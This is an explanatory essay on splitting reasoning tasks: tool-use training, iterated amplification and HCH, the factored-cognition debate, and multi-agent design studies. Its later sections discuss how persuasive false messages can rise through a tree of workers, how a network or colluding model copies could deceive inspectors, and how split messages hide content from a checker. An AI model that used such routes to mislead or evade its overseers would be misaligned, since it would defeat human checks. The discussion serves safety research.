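Itemised rewards can work well if the model has also learned to organise the task. In *D-CORE*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models that answer requests by calling software tools. In long conversations, the Qwen3 models spent much of their reasoning revisiting earlier thoughts and very little splitting up the task, which the researchers call "lazy reasoning". The models did better when prompted to split up the task before starting, so the researchers trained them to do this unprompted.

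Researchers gave the model a request, the correct tool calls and some examples, and had it divide the request into subtasks and solve them. Where one subtask depended on another, the model received the earlier results. Software joined the pieces into one line of reasoning and kept it only if its tool calls matched the correct ones. The model trained on 40,000 of these lines of reasoning, so it learned to split a request while keeping all the parts in shared context.

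This first stage made the model's attempts so similar that nearly all of them earned the same reward. In DeepSeek's formula, $A_i$ is then zero and the model learns nothing. The model had also largely stopped reconsidering its work. In a second stage of reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues added a small bonus for tokens the model was uncertain about, which brought back some variety. The main reward summed separate scores for the format and structure of the tool calls and for the names and values of their parameters.

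An earlier method, ToolRL, uses the same kind of reward without first teaching the model to split tasks. The table compares versions of Qwen3-8B on parts of BFCLv3, a benchmark for tool use.

| Training | Single requests from users | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.5% | 33.0% |
| Itemised reward (ToolRL) | 82.4% | 26.8% |
| Learning to split, then itemised reward (D-CORE) | 82.2% | 63.8% |

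With the itemised reward alone, the model did better on single requests and worse in long conversations, as one would expect if it learned to perfect each call at the expense of the whole task. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, since D-CORE also added the bonus for uncertainty and may have used different training data. D-CORE raised the larger Qwen3-14B's score in long conversations by the same 30.8 points, from 36.6% to 67.4%. On a second set of single requests, the 8B model's score fell from 88.8% to 86.4%. xLAM2-8B, a model built for tool use, still did better in long conversations, with 69.1%.

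## Whether all hard thinking can be divided: the dispute over factored cognition

D-CORE could check the model's divided reasoning because the correct tool calls were already known. Nobody has an answer key for a question such as which of two transit systems a city should build, and the city would wait years to see how its choice turned out. Researchers in factored cognition hoped to train models on such questions anyway, by dividing the questions to produce training examples. Their plan depends on people being able to divide almost any hard question, which critics doubt.

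### A model that learns from a team of its copies

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a method called *iterated amplification*. A person receives a question and puts sub-questions to copies of a model. She reads their answers and writes an answer to the whole question. A new version of the model then learns to give that answer directly, without the sub-questions, and the person starts again with copies of the new version. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses $\text{Amp}(M)$ for the procedure in which a person answers questions with access to a model $M$. In that notation, each round trains

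$$M_{n+1} \approx \text{Amp}(M_n)$$

At first the model answers at random, so it can learn to answer only the questions a person can answer alone. Once it has learned that, the person can use it to help answer slightly harder ones.

One test task shows how the rounds build on each other. A table lists which item follows each of 64 items, and the model must find the item reached after $k$ moves. A question about twelve moves can be split into two questions about six moves, with the second starting where the first ends. Questions about two or three moves need only the table. Once the model has learned to answer those, its answers can be used to work out four to seven moves, then eight to fifteen, and after five stages any number up to 63.

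On five tasks of this kind, the model learned nearly as fast as one trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. But a program split the questions in place of a person, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split realistic tasks.

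They expect that people can, partly because the teamwork is allowed to be very wasteful. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the next model still has something to learn. Gains of 10% over fifty rounds would multiply to a factor of 117. However, the new model must also keep most of what the team gained. If teamwork improves the answers by a fraction $g$ and imitation loses a fraction $l$, each round multiplies their quality by

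$$(1+g)(1-l)$$

With $g$ at 10%, progress stops once imitation loses about 9%.

### A tree of people

To study what the method could achieve at its best, researchers imagine a version with perfect imitation. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, describes a man called Hugh who can question a machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. This arrangement is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

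If Hugh passes every question on, nobody does any work. The process ends if each copy answers what he can and asks only questions smaller than his own. A mathematician might see that three lemmas would prove a theorem and ask for each of them, and the copy who gets the first lemma might ask for three simpler ones. If the questions can be circular, the definition of HCH no longer determines its answers. For instance, every copy might return the same persuasive nonsense because the copy he consulted had returned it. Christiano accepts that somebody would have to rule out such cases.

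If each person has one day and can ask ten questions, a tree of ten levels contains about 1.1 billion people and three million years of work. Christiano guessed that such a tree might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if its members could also refer each other to earlier workers. He said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter who had asked him pointed out that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

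The argument for trusting HCH is that it consists entirely of people trying to answer the question in front of them, so no part of it searches for whatever scores highest on a flawed measure. The argument for its power is that it can use an enormous number of people. Both arguments fail when people can't divide the question. The person at the top then receives poor answers and may be unable to tell. Developers could train a model for such questions by another method, such as rewarding results, but they would lose their reason for trusting it.

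Capability matters for safety too, because developers have little incentive to use a safe method that produces much weaker systems. Christiano did not know whether a real version of HCH would be as capable as a system built with the same learning technique but without HCH. He guessed that a version trained by reinforcement probably would be and that versions based on prediction probably would not.

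### Ten minutes and a page of notes

Ought tried to find out how far people can divide hard thinking. In autumn 2018 it ran an experiment called Relay, with puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that combine mathematics and programming. A typical puzzle would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then handed both to someone new.

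By Ought's count at the time, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 problems, about 47 hours of work in total. They solved four. Fifteen of the problems had fewer than five attempts, so each of those received at most forty minutes of work. Many relays therefore stopped before one person working without interruption would probably have finished.

One player remembers opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing all ten minutes to read them. The longest relay had 41 players and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that no player found within their turn. Players couldn't be sure that strangers hadn't left such bugs behind. Some would have struggled with the puzzles even with unlimited time. A participant told the AI safety researcher John Wentworth that the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would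 ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn.

Other turns went better. One relay needed a fast test for prime numbers, which a player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. Ought also found that it helped when players spent part of their turn preparing for the next one by simplifying the notes or writing tests.

Tidying matters because the notes could otherwise grow until they take a whole turn to read. Suppose each player adds half a minute of reading to the notes. The twenty-first player then spends all ten minutes reading, and so does everyone after that. The first twenty players do 105 minutes of useful work between them, and later players can add nothing. If somebody keeps the notes down to three minutes of reading, every turn leaves seven minutes for progress, and the relay can continue indefinitely.

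Relay let each player see the original problem and all the notes, so it mainly tested how well people hand over unfinished work. Ought's other system, Mosaic, came closer to HCH. It divided a question into a tree of workspaces, and each participant saw one at a time, usually for 90 seconds. Over two months, groups of seven to ten people used it in seven one-hour sessions, working almost entirely on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one or two hours when divided, so the groups finished only a few. Ought thought the groups could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. It described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and planned to limit the length of messages instead of the time, because the rush had made the work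 harder than necessary.

The trials rightly changed few minds. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who is more hopeful about factored cognition than Wentworth, had predicted that ten minutes would be nearly impossible for one of the harder puzzles. If an optimist gives a short trial with strangers a 90% chance of failing and a pessimist gives it 98%, a failure should move someone undecided between the two views from 50% to only 52% in favour of the pessimist. A success would have been much more informative. Ought called the experiments exploratory and never made a controlled comparison with people working alone.

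### One part that won't divide

Wentworth was glad that Ought ran the experiment, but he thought anyone who knew how real companies work could have predicted the result. He says his *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022) is deliberately one-sided. The summary of his argument below includes explanations he gave in the discussion afterwards.

1. Some problems divide well. Assembly lines prove it, and so do competitive markets in interchangeable goods.
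2. A general method for making advanced AI safe needs more than some. People have to divide the original problem, then each part of it, until one worker can handle every piece.
3. People often can't divide intellectual work without missing something crucial, as anyone who has worked at a technology company knows.
4. One such part is enough to ruin the result, and the whole problem has a great many parts.

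Wentworth supports the third premise with the example of a business owner who knows what the business needs and draws up a contract with a lawyer who knows the law. He expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would produce a much better one. People have for centuries had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but he sees no good general solution.

A small chance of failure at each part adds up when there are many parts, as it does in a long chain of steps. But an indivisible part breaks the method only if it is too big for one worker to solve whole and there is no way round it. If a problem has three independent routes to a solution and each has a 10% chance of running into an indivisible part, the chance that all three are blocked is one in a thousand. Real routes are unlikely to be independent, since the same central difficulty tends to turn up on each. Neither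 office experience nor this calculation can establish how many ways round it there are.

A commenter objected that companies do divide intellectual work, because nearly every start-up that sells for more than $100 million has over a hundred employees. Wentworth replied that a hundred people can certainly do more in a month than one can, but factored cognition requires the group to succeed without any member understanding a large share of the job. An engineer in the discussion wrote that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only because they constantly explain things to each other. Sometimes, for example, the best solution to a problem with a laser is to change the software. He expected the project to collapse if a hundred people replaced the ten and each had a tenth of the time.

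### Would copies cooperate better than colleagues?

Employees also compete for credit, budgets and promotion, which a tree of identical copies would have no reason to do. The computer engineer Wei Dai made this objection to Wentworth. In the economic theories Dai had studied, organisations are inefficient largely because their members want different things, so the failures of human bureaucracies may be a poor guide to HCH, where every copy would have the same goal. Dai was pessimistic about HCH for other reasons, but he thought Wentworth had not justified his confidence.

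Wentworth answered that people with a common goal still lack information about each other's work. He had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who sincerely tried to help each other but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another commenter described a shared house early in the covid pandemic. The residents trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating rules about visits and takeaway food. They saved most of that time once each of them paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million risk of infection. Residents could judge from the price how much an outing would affect the others, which they could not learn from goodwill alone.

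Dai accepted the point about information but doubted that it mattered as much for HCH, where labour is free and unlimited. If it takes a thousand hours to find out how an action affects somebody else, those hours are available. This reply works well when the information fits into a message and somebody knows to ask for it. It helps less when a worker doesn't realise that a decision affects anyone else.

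Shah added that designers need to work out a careful procedure for cooperating only once, because every copy can follow it, while a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this, but thought that researchers should then be testing such procedures on people. Shah also said that a very large tree might use strategies that no human organisation can. A hundred rounds of amplification with two sub-questions each correspond to a tree of roughly $2^{100}$ workers, which is more than $10^{30}$. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow and that he saw no reason to expect this to reverse.

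Logan Zoellner's *A Deceptively Simple Argument in favor of Problem Factorization* (2022) avoids the comparison with bureaucracies. It argues that if some intelligent and conscientious group of people could work out how to make advanced AI safe, AIs that imitate the group should be able to do so too. Zoellner did not particularly endorse the argument and wanted to hear objections. One reader replied that developers might imitate the wrong group, and that an AI that copies people's actions may not perform them at the right moments. The argument is also too weak to establish factored cognition, because a research group that succeeds probably spends years in conversation. It therefore supports imitating a whole institute rather than a tree of strangers who each work for an hour. Wentworth himself expected copies of him to do fairly well in something like a society, with small teams, open forums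 and rewards for solving problems.

### What rises to the top of the tree

Workers could mislead the person at the top even if they all mean well, because each has to choose which answers to pass up. Wentworth imagines someone deep in the tree who ignores the assigned question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the next person passes it on, whether or not it is true.

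Christiano's tree of ten levels has a billion workers at the bottom. Suppose one in a million writes a false alarm that each person above passes on half the time. That makes a thousand alarms, and eight people have to pass each one on before it reaches the top, so about four arrive. Now suppose only one in a hundred million writes an alarm that 99% of people would pass on. There are ten of these, and about nine arrive. A larger tree can produce more extreme messages, and each level selects for the most persuasive ones.

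The example assumes that nobody checks anything. True answers can be persuasive too, and the tree is meant to pass them on. The danger arises when a false answer can be more convincing than a true one and no test can tell them apart. Eloquence doesn't help a worker who reports the factors of a number, since anyone can multiply them to check. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if the tree could run experiments. Shah agreed that this kind of selection could become a major problem, but he didn't think real organisations provide good evidence that it makes teams useless.

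### Good questions come from earlier answers

In the final essay of *Factored Cognition*, Rafael Harth looks for the difficulty in what a single worker can do in an hour. He thinks that ordinary thought also breaks problems into subproblems. To multiply 12 by 17, he first works out 10 × 17 and 2 × 17. But a person thinking alone can alternate between asking and answering millions of times, and every answer improves the next question. A worker in HCH has time for only a few rounds, even if the answers she receives are excellent.

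Harth's model makes each answer worth a fixed fraction $c$ of the progress so far, because people who understand a problem better ask better questions about it. After $t$ questions, starting from one unit, progress is

$$f(t) = (1+c)^t$$

Suppose that $c$ is 0.1 for the worker in HCH, who asks 60 questions in her hour and so reaches about 304 units. A lone thinker spends only a few seconds on each question, so suppose that each answer is worth a thousandth as much to him. He matches her total after about 57,000 questions and then goes far beyond it, whereas she has run out of time. In this model, there is a level of difficulty above which a worker fails even if every answer she gets from below is perfect, so the whole tree fails above that level too.

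She could ask the tree what to ask next. Harth doubts that this helps much, since finding the ideal questions may be about as hard as solving the problem. When he gets stuck, he usually lacks a new way of looking at the problem, and answering a known subproblem would not give him one. The value of $c$ is invented, and the model leaves out the possibility that a worker passes her half-formed understanding to a successor, as the relay players tried to do.

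Text is the other bottleneck. Workers on one branch of the tree may spend a thousand hours on a question, but the person who asked it receives only what they wrote down. They may have discovered something that matters more to the whole problem than the question they were given, and left it out because they weren't asked about it. Letting workers consult earlier workers again would recover some of this information, but Harth did not expect it to recover the rest.

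He gave an 85% chance that Ought would not solve the hardest exercise in a textbook using people who were new to the subject and had thirty minutes each. Before writing the essays, he would have said 50% to 60%. Shah didn't expect a small group to manage it either, but thought much larger trees with automated help might still work, so this test would also have done little to settle the disagreement.

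Harth was more hopeful about debate, where a system that already understands the problem chooses how to split it. Checking a proof is easier to divide than finding one. In one of his examples, a proof from university algebra breaks into seven claims, and a judge who knows only school mathematics can check one of them, that

$$\lambda^2+\lambda+1 = \left(\lambda+\tfrac12\right)^2+\tfrac34$$

The student who has to invent the proof gets no such help. She has to think of using this identity in the first place.

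### Insight and skills that nobody can write down

Thinking of the identity is a small case of *insight*, where the hard part is noticing that two things belong together. If an investigation produces a thousand findings, in a hundred branches of ten, there are 499,500 pairs of findings, and only 4,500 of them lie within a single branch. Workers who see only their own branch can therefore notice fewer than 1% of the possible connections between pairs. A big enough tree could give every pair to a separate worker, but doing the same for every group of three would require 166 million workers. Each worker must also recognise an important connection without knowing the rest of the investigation. Harth excludes such exhaustive search from his verdict on HCH, because it would make almost any method look powerful.

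*Tacit knowledge*, which people have but can't put into words, is a difficulty for factored cognition even when nobody needs a new idea. An experienced mathematician senses which approach will fail from having seen thousands of examples. A colleague can ask for her verdict but can't acquire her judgement from a paragraph of advice. Harth argues that a worker with an hour can't learn any skill that takes longer than an hour to acquire, however many people she consults. The objection about calculus is serious for the same reason, since the tree could contain every fact in the textbook and still have no member who can use those facts fluently.

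Iterated amplification may escape part of this objection because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, the trained model only has to match the team's answers and may reach them in a completely different way. After many examples, it might develop a feel for whole problems that no worker ever had. Present-day language models can also already do calculus, so they would not spend their day learning it. But the person at the top has to combine answers that depend on skills she can't inspect. If she trusts those answers anyway, the division no longer explains why the final answer deserves trust, but if she insists on reasons she can follow, she may lose the benefit of those skills. Christiano saw a similar tension in HCH, where a more cautious human makes the system less capable but more likely to respect human interests.

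### Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Wentworth argues in a separate essay that even if people could divide every problem and check every piece, the result might still be unsafe. Transistors are simple, well-understood switches with no aims of their own, but if dangerous AI is possible at all, somebody can build it out of them. An inspector who confirmed that each transistor switched correctly would learn nothing about what the program was doing.

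Secret codes provide an exact example. To hide the message 1011, a sender picks four random digits, say 0110, and flips each digit of the message where the random string has a 1, which gives 1101. One worker carries 0110 and another carries 1101. Each string is random by itself, so an inspector who sees only one learns nothing about the message, however clever she is. Anyone with both can recover it at once.

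Wentworth allows an exception when the parts are themselves capable agents that understand the whole system and want it to be safe, because each can then work out how its own actions will affect the outcome. The workers in HCH can't do this, because they see too little. One critic replied that people regularly combine parts they understand into very complicated systems that they also understand, so the task is mainly large-scale engineering. He thinks the real problem is that equally powerful systems that nobody understands may be much easier to build. Optimists about HCH also tend to think that ordinary sentences can carry enough information between workers, whereas Wentworth doubts this because clients so often fail to tell a supplier what they want.

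A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC, unrelated to ARC Prize) reaches a similar conclusion in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, though about the inside of a neural network rather than a team of workers. He notes that no single neuron can deceive anyone, but that the network still might, because deception would lie in how the neurons interact. He therefore wants to break a network into pieces that are harmless on their own and can't combine to do harm. In practice, ARC looks for pieces that are simple and, as far as anyone can tell, unrelated to each other.

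The second condition greatly affects how errors add up. Suppose each of 10,000 pieces can push an estimate one unit too high or too low. If the pushes are unrelated, most cancel out and leave a typical error of about 100, compared with 10,000 if they all go the same way. ARC's method remains unfinished, and the researcher says it still lacks a non-trivial example of hidden structure that the group fully understands.

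Copies of a single model fit this condition poorly. Dai hoped that identical workers with one goal would cooperate better than colleagues do, and they might, but they have also learned the same mistakes from the same training. If that training gave them a harmful aim, they could pursue it together without communicating. Partly for this reason, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* adds a check in which the person and her assistants, which are copies of the model in training, examine that model whenever the target it imitates changes.

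## How finely to split, and who keeps the whole in view

A developer can build a system for a particular job without knowing whether all hard thinking can be divided. The developer still has to decide how finely to split the job, how much each worker sees, and whether anyone reviews the whole. Each decision can prevent some kinds of error, but also affects how much computation the system uses and how easily a person can check its work.

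### Matching the split to the task

*Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of splitting a task, using GPT-4o mini. In some, the model answered directly or reasoned in one continuous response. In others, it wrote a full plan and carried it out in separate calls, either one after another or with independent steps in parallel. In a method called ReAct, it took one step at a time and chose the next after seeing the result.

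| Task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Plan, then steps in sequence | Plan, then parallel steps | One step at a time (ReAct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 32.8 | 93.5 | 92.5 | 90.8 | 91.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 17.1 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| Writing code | 83.6 | 86.2 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 89.9 |
| Story containing five trivia answers | 46.5 | 49.6 | 62.5 | 64.3 | 61.5 |
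| Questions linking several facts | 60.3 | 63.2 | 63.0 | 65.2 | 53.3 |

Separate calls helped most with the story task, probably because the model can answer each trivia question without knowing the others. But carrying out a plan in sequence on that task took about ten times as many tokens as the single-response method that used the most. Separate calls did not help with school mathematics.

The team therefore had the model choose a method for each question. A second call rated confidence in the solution, and if the rating was below 0.7, the system tried another method, up to three times. It settled on a single response about 85% of the time. On the coding problems, it scored 88.6% with an average of 846 tokens. Starting with a random method instead gave 87.2% with 2,782 tokens, so choosing well mainly saved computation.

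The model has to judge what kind of work a question needs from its wording, and the rules in its prompt came from patterns in these same tests. Those patterns may not hold on other tasks. On a different set of coding tasks, graded by another model, chain of thought did better than ReAct. But the strategy also balanced accuracy and cost well on a reading test that was not used to design it.

Liu and colleagues also varied the size of the model that planned the steps and the model that carried them out. On competition mathematics, using a larger model to carry out the steps raised accuracy much more than using a larger planner. The plan still matters, since GPT-5.2 did much better on the interdependent problems described earlier when it had hints on how to divide the work. A weak planner may be good enough when the order of the steps is fairly obvious, but not when the main difficulty is working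 out what the steps are.

### The best size for a piece

A single long response avoids handing work over, but earlier reasoning can interfere with later reasoning. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) put several unrelated competition problems in one request and scored only the last. All five open models (7 to 120 billion parameters) did worse on the last problem when others came before it. Three commercial models held up better, but the team tested them only on single problems and groups of four because of the cost.

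While three of the open models worked on the last problem, their middle and later layers gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems. This shows that the earlier reasoning still had some influence, but not that it caused the errors. The team also counted responses that reached the length limit as wrong, which may explain part of the decline.

Golikov and colleagues suggest that a model can do only so much work reliably before it needs to summarise its results and start afresh. If the pieces of work are too large, old reasoning gets in the way. If they are too small, the model spends much of its effort on summaries and may lose an unfinished line of thought. Nobody knows the best size, or whether it grows with model size.

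A rough calculation shows what the answer depends on. As in the earlier account of long responses, suppose that the error rate starts at $\varepsilon_0$ and grows by $g$ with each step, and that a fresh context resets it. Suppose also that each piece has a chance $h$ of an error in the handover. With pieces of $m$ steps, the average number of errors per step is about

$$\varepsilon_0 + \frac{g\,m}{2} + \frac{h}{m}$$

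This is smallest when $m = \sqrt{2h/g}$. If $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.02, $g$ is 0.001 and one handover in twenty goes wrong, the best size is ten steps. A hundred-step task then has about three errors on average, compared with about seven if every step is a separate piece or all hundred are in one piece. If one handover in five goes wrong, the best size rises to twenty steps.

The best size for each piece therefore depends on the task as well as the model. MAKER could hand over after every move because a short list of disk positions contained everything the next worker needed. A half-finished legal argument is much harder to pass on. Smaller pieces are also easier for a person to check individually, but they create more handovers, which also need checking.

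### Two accounts from June 2025

In June 2025, two companies published apparently opposite advice on sharing information. Yan's case for a single agent appeared on 12 June. The next day, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a product in which a lead agent plans an investigation and gives parts of it to subagents, which search in parallel, each in its own context, and return condensed findings.

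The system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal research test. One task was to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The subagents could divide the companies among themselves, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

The extra agents also used far more computation. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many. On a separate web-search test, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work, and Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with equal token use.

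Isolating subagents from one another caused problems even in research tasks. When early versions of the lead agent told subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The developers then had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

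Yan argued that written instructions can't settle everything, because "actions carry implicit decisions". His example was coding tools of 2024, in which a large model described a change to a program and a small model rewrote the file. The small model often made the wrong edit because the description was slightly ambiguous. By 2025, a single model usually did both jobs. Yan also wanted each worker to see the full record of what the others had done. He thought copying the user's request to every worker was not enough, since the lead agent may have learned important details from earlier conversation or from its tools.

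Sharing the full record prevents some of these conflicts, but it gives the workers much more to read. If ten workers act in sequence, and each produces 5,000 tokens and reads everything produced before it, they read a total of 225,000 tokens in addition to the original task. They also can't work at the same time, and irrelevant parts of the record may distract them. Yan suggested having another model compress the history into its main events and decisions, but warned that this is hard to do well.

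The two accounts disagree less than their titles suggest. Anthropic wrote that multi-agent systems are a poor fit when all agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, and that most coding offers fewer truly parallel tasks than research. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* explains that agents can divide reading more easily than writing. Agents that write incompatible code create a new problem, rather than just wasting some effort as they would by reading the same report. According to eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), Yan allows extra agents to research or review in a later essay, as long as only one writes.

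### Comparing them on the same tasks

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements, using the same tools, prompts and overall limit on computation for all five. In the multi-agent arrangements, the agents worked independently, debated with each other, reported to a lead agent, or reported to a lead agent and also had some direct discussion. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. It covered 260 of the 270 possible combinations because one model was no longer available for two of the task sets. The table shows a single agent's average success rate and the relative change for two of the alternatives.

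| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Lead agent with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Several agents can research a merger at once because the question divides naturally into regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations. Making an object in Minecraft is harder to divide. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the blocks in place and crafted the wall. The system with a lead agent assigned one worker to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Messages between them used up computation they needed for the task.

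These results support Yan's warning about work with many dependencies and Anthropic's claim that some research divides well. But on web searches, even agents that debated each other scored only 9% higher than a single agent, far less than the gain Anthropic reported. The tests and models differ, so the gap doesn't show how much of Anthropic's gain came from a larger budget.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The evidence for this threshold is mixed. It matched 15 of 16 results on the software and command-line tasks, but the statistical term that represents it was no longer significant when the team allowed for similarities among results from the same set of tasks. The command-line tasks also show that a low single-agent score doesn't guarantee a gain from adding agents. With only six sets of tasks, the effect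 of that score is hard to separate from the effect of how well a task divides.

They also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and a system with a lead agent 4.4 times, but these numbers are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures. The rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Budgets may not have been equal in practice, since the lead-agent system succeeded about as often as the single agent but had less than a third as many successes per token. The software and command-line results rest on only 20 tasks each. The researchers also did not tune the prompts for each arrangement, although Anthropic found that clear instructions for delegating mattered a great deal.

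More agents also need more coordination. When Kim's team varied the number of agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when the agents debated. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as teams grew.

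For example, let the work itself take $W$ tokens and let each pair of agents exchange $k$ tokens. The average for each of $n$ agents is

$$\frac{W}{n} + \frac{k(n-1)}{2}$$

If $W = 32k$, the number of tokens per agent is lowest with eight agents, but together they use $60k$ tokens, nearly twice as many as one agent working alone. The extra tokens may be worthwhile if the eight agents finish sooner or produce better work, but the number of tokens per agent doesn't measure speed or quality.

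### Changing the plan and reading the result

Even a well-informed worker may carry out a step that no longer makes sense. If the travel assistant's first search shows that the funeral has moved to Thursday, an assistant following a fixed plan will still book a hotel for Friday. A system that replans reads each result before choosing the next step.

In tests by Liu and colleagues, ReAct did better on code than a fixed plan carried out in sequence. It also scored higher, 62.7 to 54.3, when a story had to include ten trivia answers. The fixed plan did better on competition mathematics and on questions linking several facts. Replanning should help most when a completed step gives the model new information about the world, but steps in these tests often gave none because the study did not examine external tools. Replanning takes extra computation and makes it harder to run steps in parallel.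 A person can approve a fixed plan before work begins, but has to follow a changing plan as it develops.

Anthropic's lead agent reads the findings of each group of subagents, then decides whether to change its strategy or start more searches. In the version described in 2025, it had to wait for the whole group to finish. It couldn't redirect a subagent that was going wrong, and one slow search could delay everything else.

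A final review can catch remaining problems. In *Select-Then-Decompose*, removing the confidence check lowered the coding score from 88.6% to 86.0%, and the check used only about 12% more tokens. Kim and colleagues found that agents overlooked something already established in 8.3% of cases with a lead agent and 24.1% when they worked independently. The lead agent compared the workers' answers, while the independent system only joined them.

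However, a reviewer can only judge what it receives. If a subagent leaves an important document out of its summary, the lead agent may still find the summary consistent. Anthropic's system ends with a separate agent that searches the documents for the source of each claim. This makes the report easier for a person to check, but it doesn't reveal important omissions.

### A model that calls copies of itself

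A reviewer may not be able to read very long material all at once. The recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, keep the whole text available without putting it all in any one model's context. The main model, called the root, at first sees only basic information, such as the text's length and opening words, and accesses the rest through code.

For instance, the root can write a loop that sends each of 3,000 customer complaints to a separate call, stores a category for each and counts the categories, so it doesn't have to write 3,000 instructions or read 3,000 replies. Only a short excerpt of anything the code prints enters its context, but it can return to the original text. By contrast, a lead agent that has only its workers' reports can't recover what they left out.

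*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a stricter form of recursion, in which the model opens a new context for a subproblem and passes only the answer back to the earlier context. This keeps the earlier context short but loses anything else the model found while solving the subproblem.

Zhang and colleagues tested their recursive method on questions that require information from several of 1,000 documents, totalling 6 to 11 million tokens, which was more than GPT-5 could take in directly. The recursive system answered 91.3% correctly, at an average cost of $0.99 per question. An agent that summarised the documents as it went answered 70.5% correctly, at $0.57. But OpenCode, a coding agent, scored 94.0% when it had the documents in a file. The main advantage on this task probably came from being able to search the text without loading all of it, rather than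 from recursion.

Recursion mattered more when the answer depended on nearly every part of the text. On the questions about pairs of entries, GPT-5 scored 58.0 when the root could call ordinary models and 76.0 when the models it called could make further calls, down to a third level. With Qwen3-Coder on the original Oolong questions, the same change lowered the score from 48.0 to 32.0. This model often wrote code with syntax errors, and extra levels gave it more chances to make them.

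On the Oolong questions, one level of recursion with GPT-5 cost an average of $0.43, compared with $0.14 for reading the text once. Across all the tests, a typical recursive run was cheaper than a single pass, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average. A person can read the root's code to see how it divided the text, although checking every answer inside a large loop would take much longer. The root has to choose a sensible way to divide the text from very little information. Its first attempt had an important effect on the final score, and examples in the prompt improved it even when they came from an unrelated task.

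### The three prescriptions again

The 78-year-old woman's doctors had already split her care finely enough to treat each complaint well, so splitting it further would not have protected her kidneys. If her family doctor had handled all three complaints, one person would have known about every drug, but a family doctor knows less about hearts and knees than the specialists do. Another option is to keep the specialists and add a question about all their work, such as how the drugs together affect her kidneys.

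The clinicians could send each other their full notes, but the orthopaedic clinic would then have to find one relevant line among many pages. A current list of her medicines is much quicker to read. It should give the active ingredients, because the name of a combination tablet may not reveal that it contains a diuretic. Even a perfect list helps only with drugs already prescribed. The family doctor, who prescribed first, could not have seen the other two prescriptions, so someone should review the earlier prescriptions each time a new one is written.

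A pharmacist can review the whole list at the end. Three drugs form three pairs and one group of three, while ten drugs form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so software is useful for looking up known interactions. The medical evidence doesn't yet settle whether checking pairs is enough. If most of the risk comes from the diuretic and the painkiller, as the 2026 Japanese study suggests, checking pairs will find it. If the danger appears only when a patient takes all three drugs, as in the British study, the software has to check groups of three as well. The pharmacist also can't tell from the list alone which drug to change, because that depends on how badly the patient needs each one. The pharmacist would have to ask the clinicians who prescribed them.
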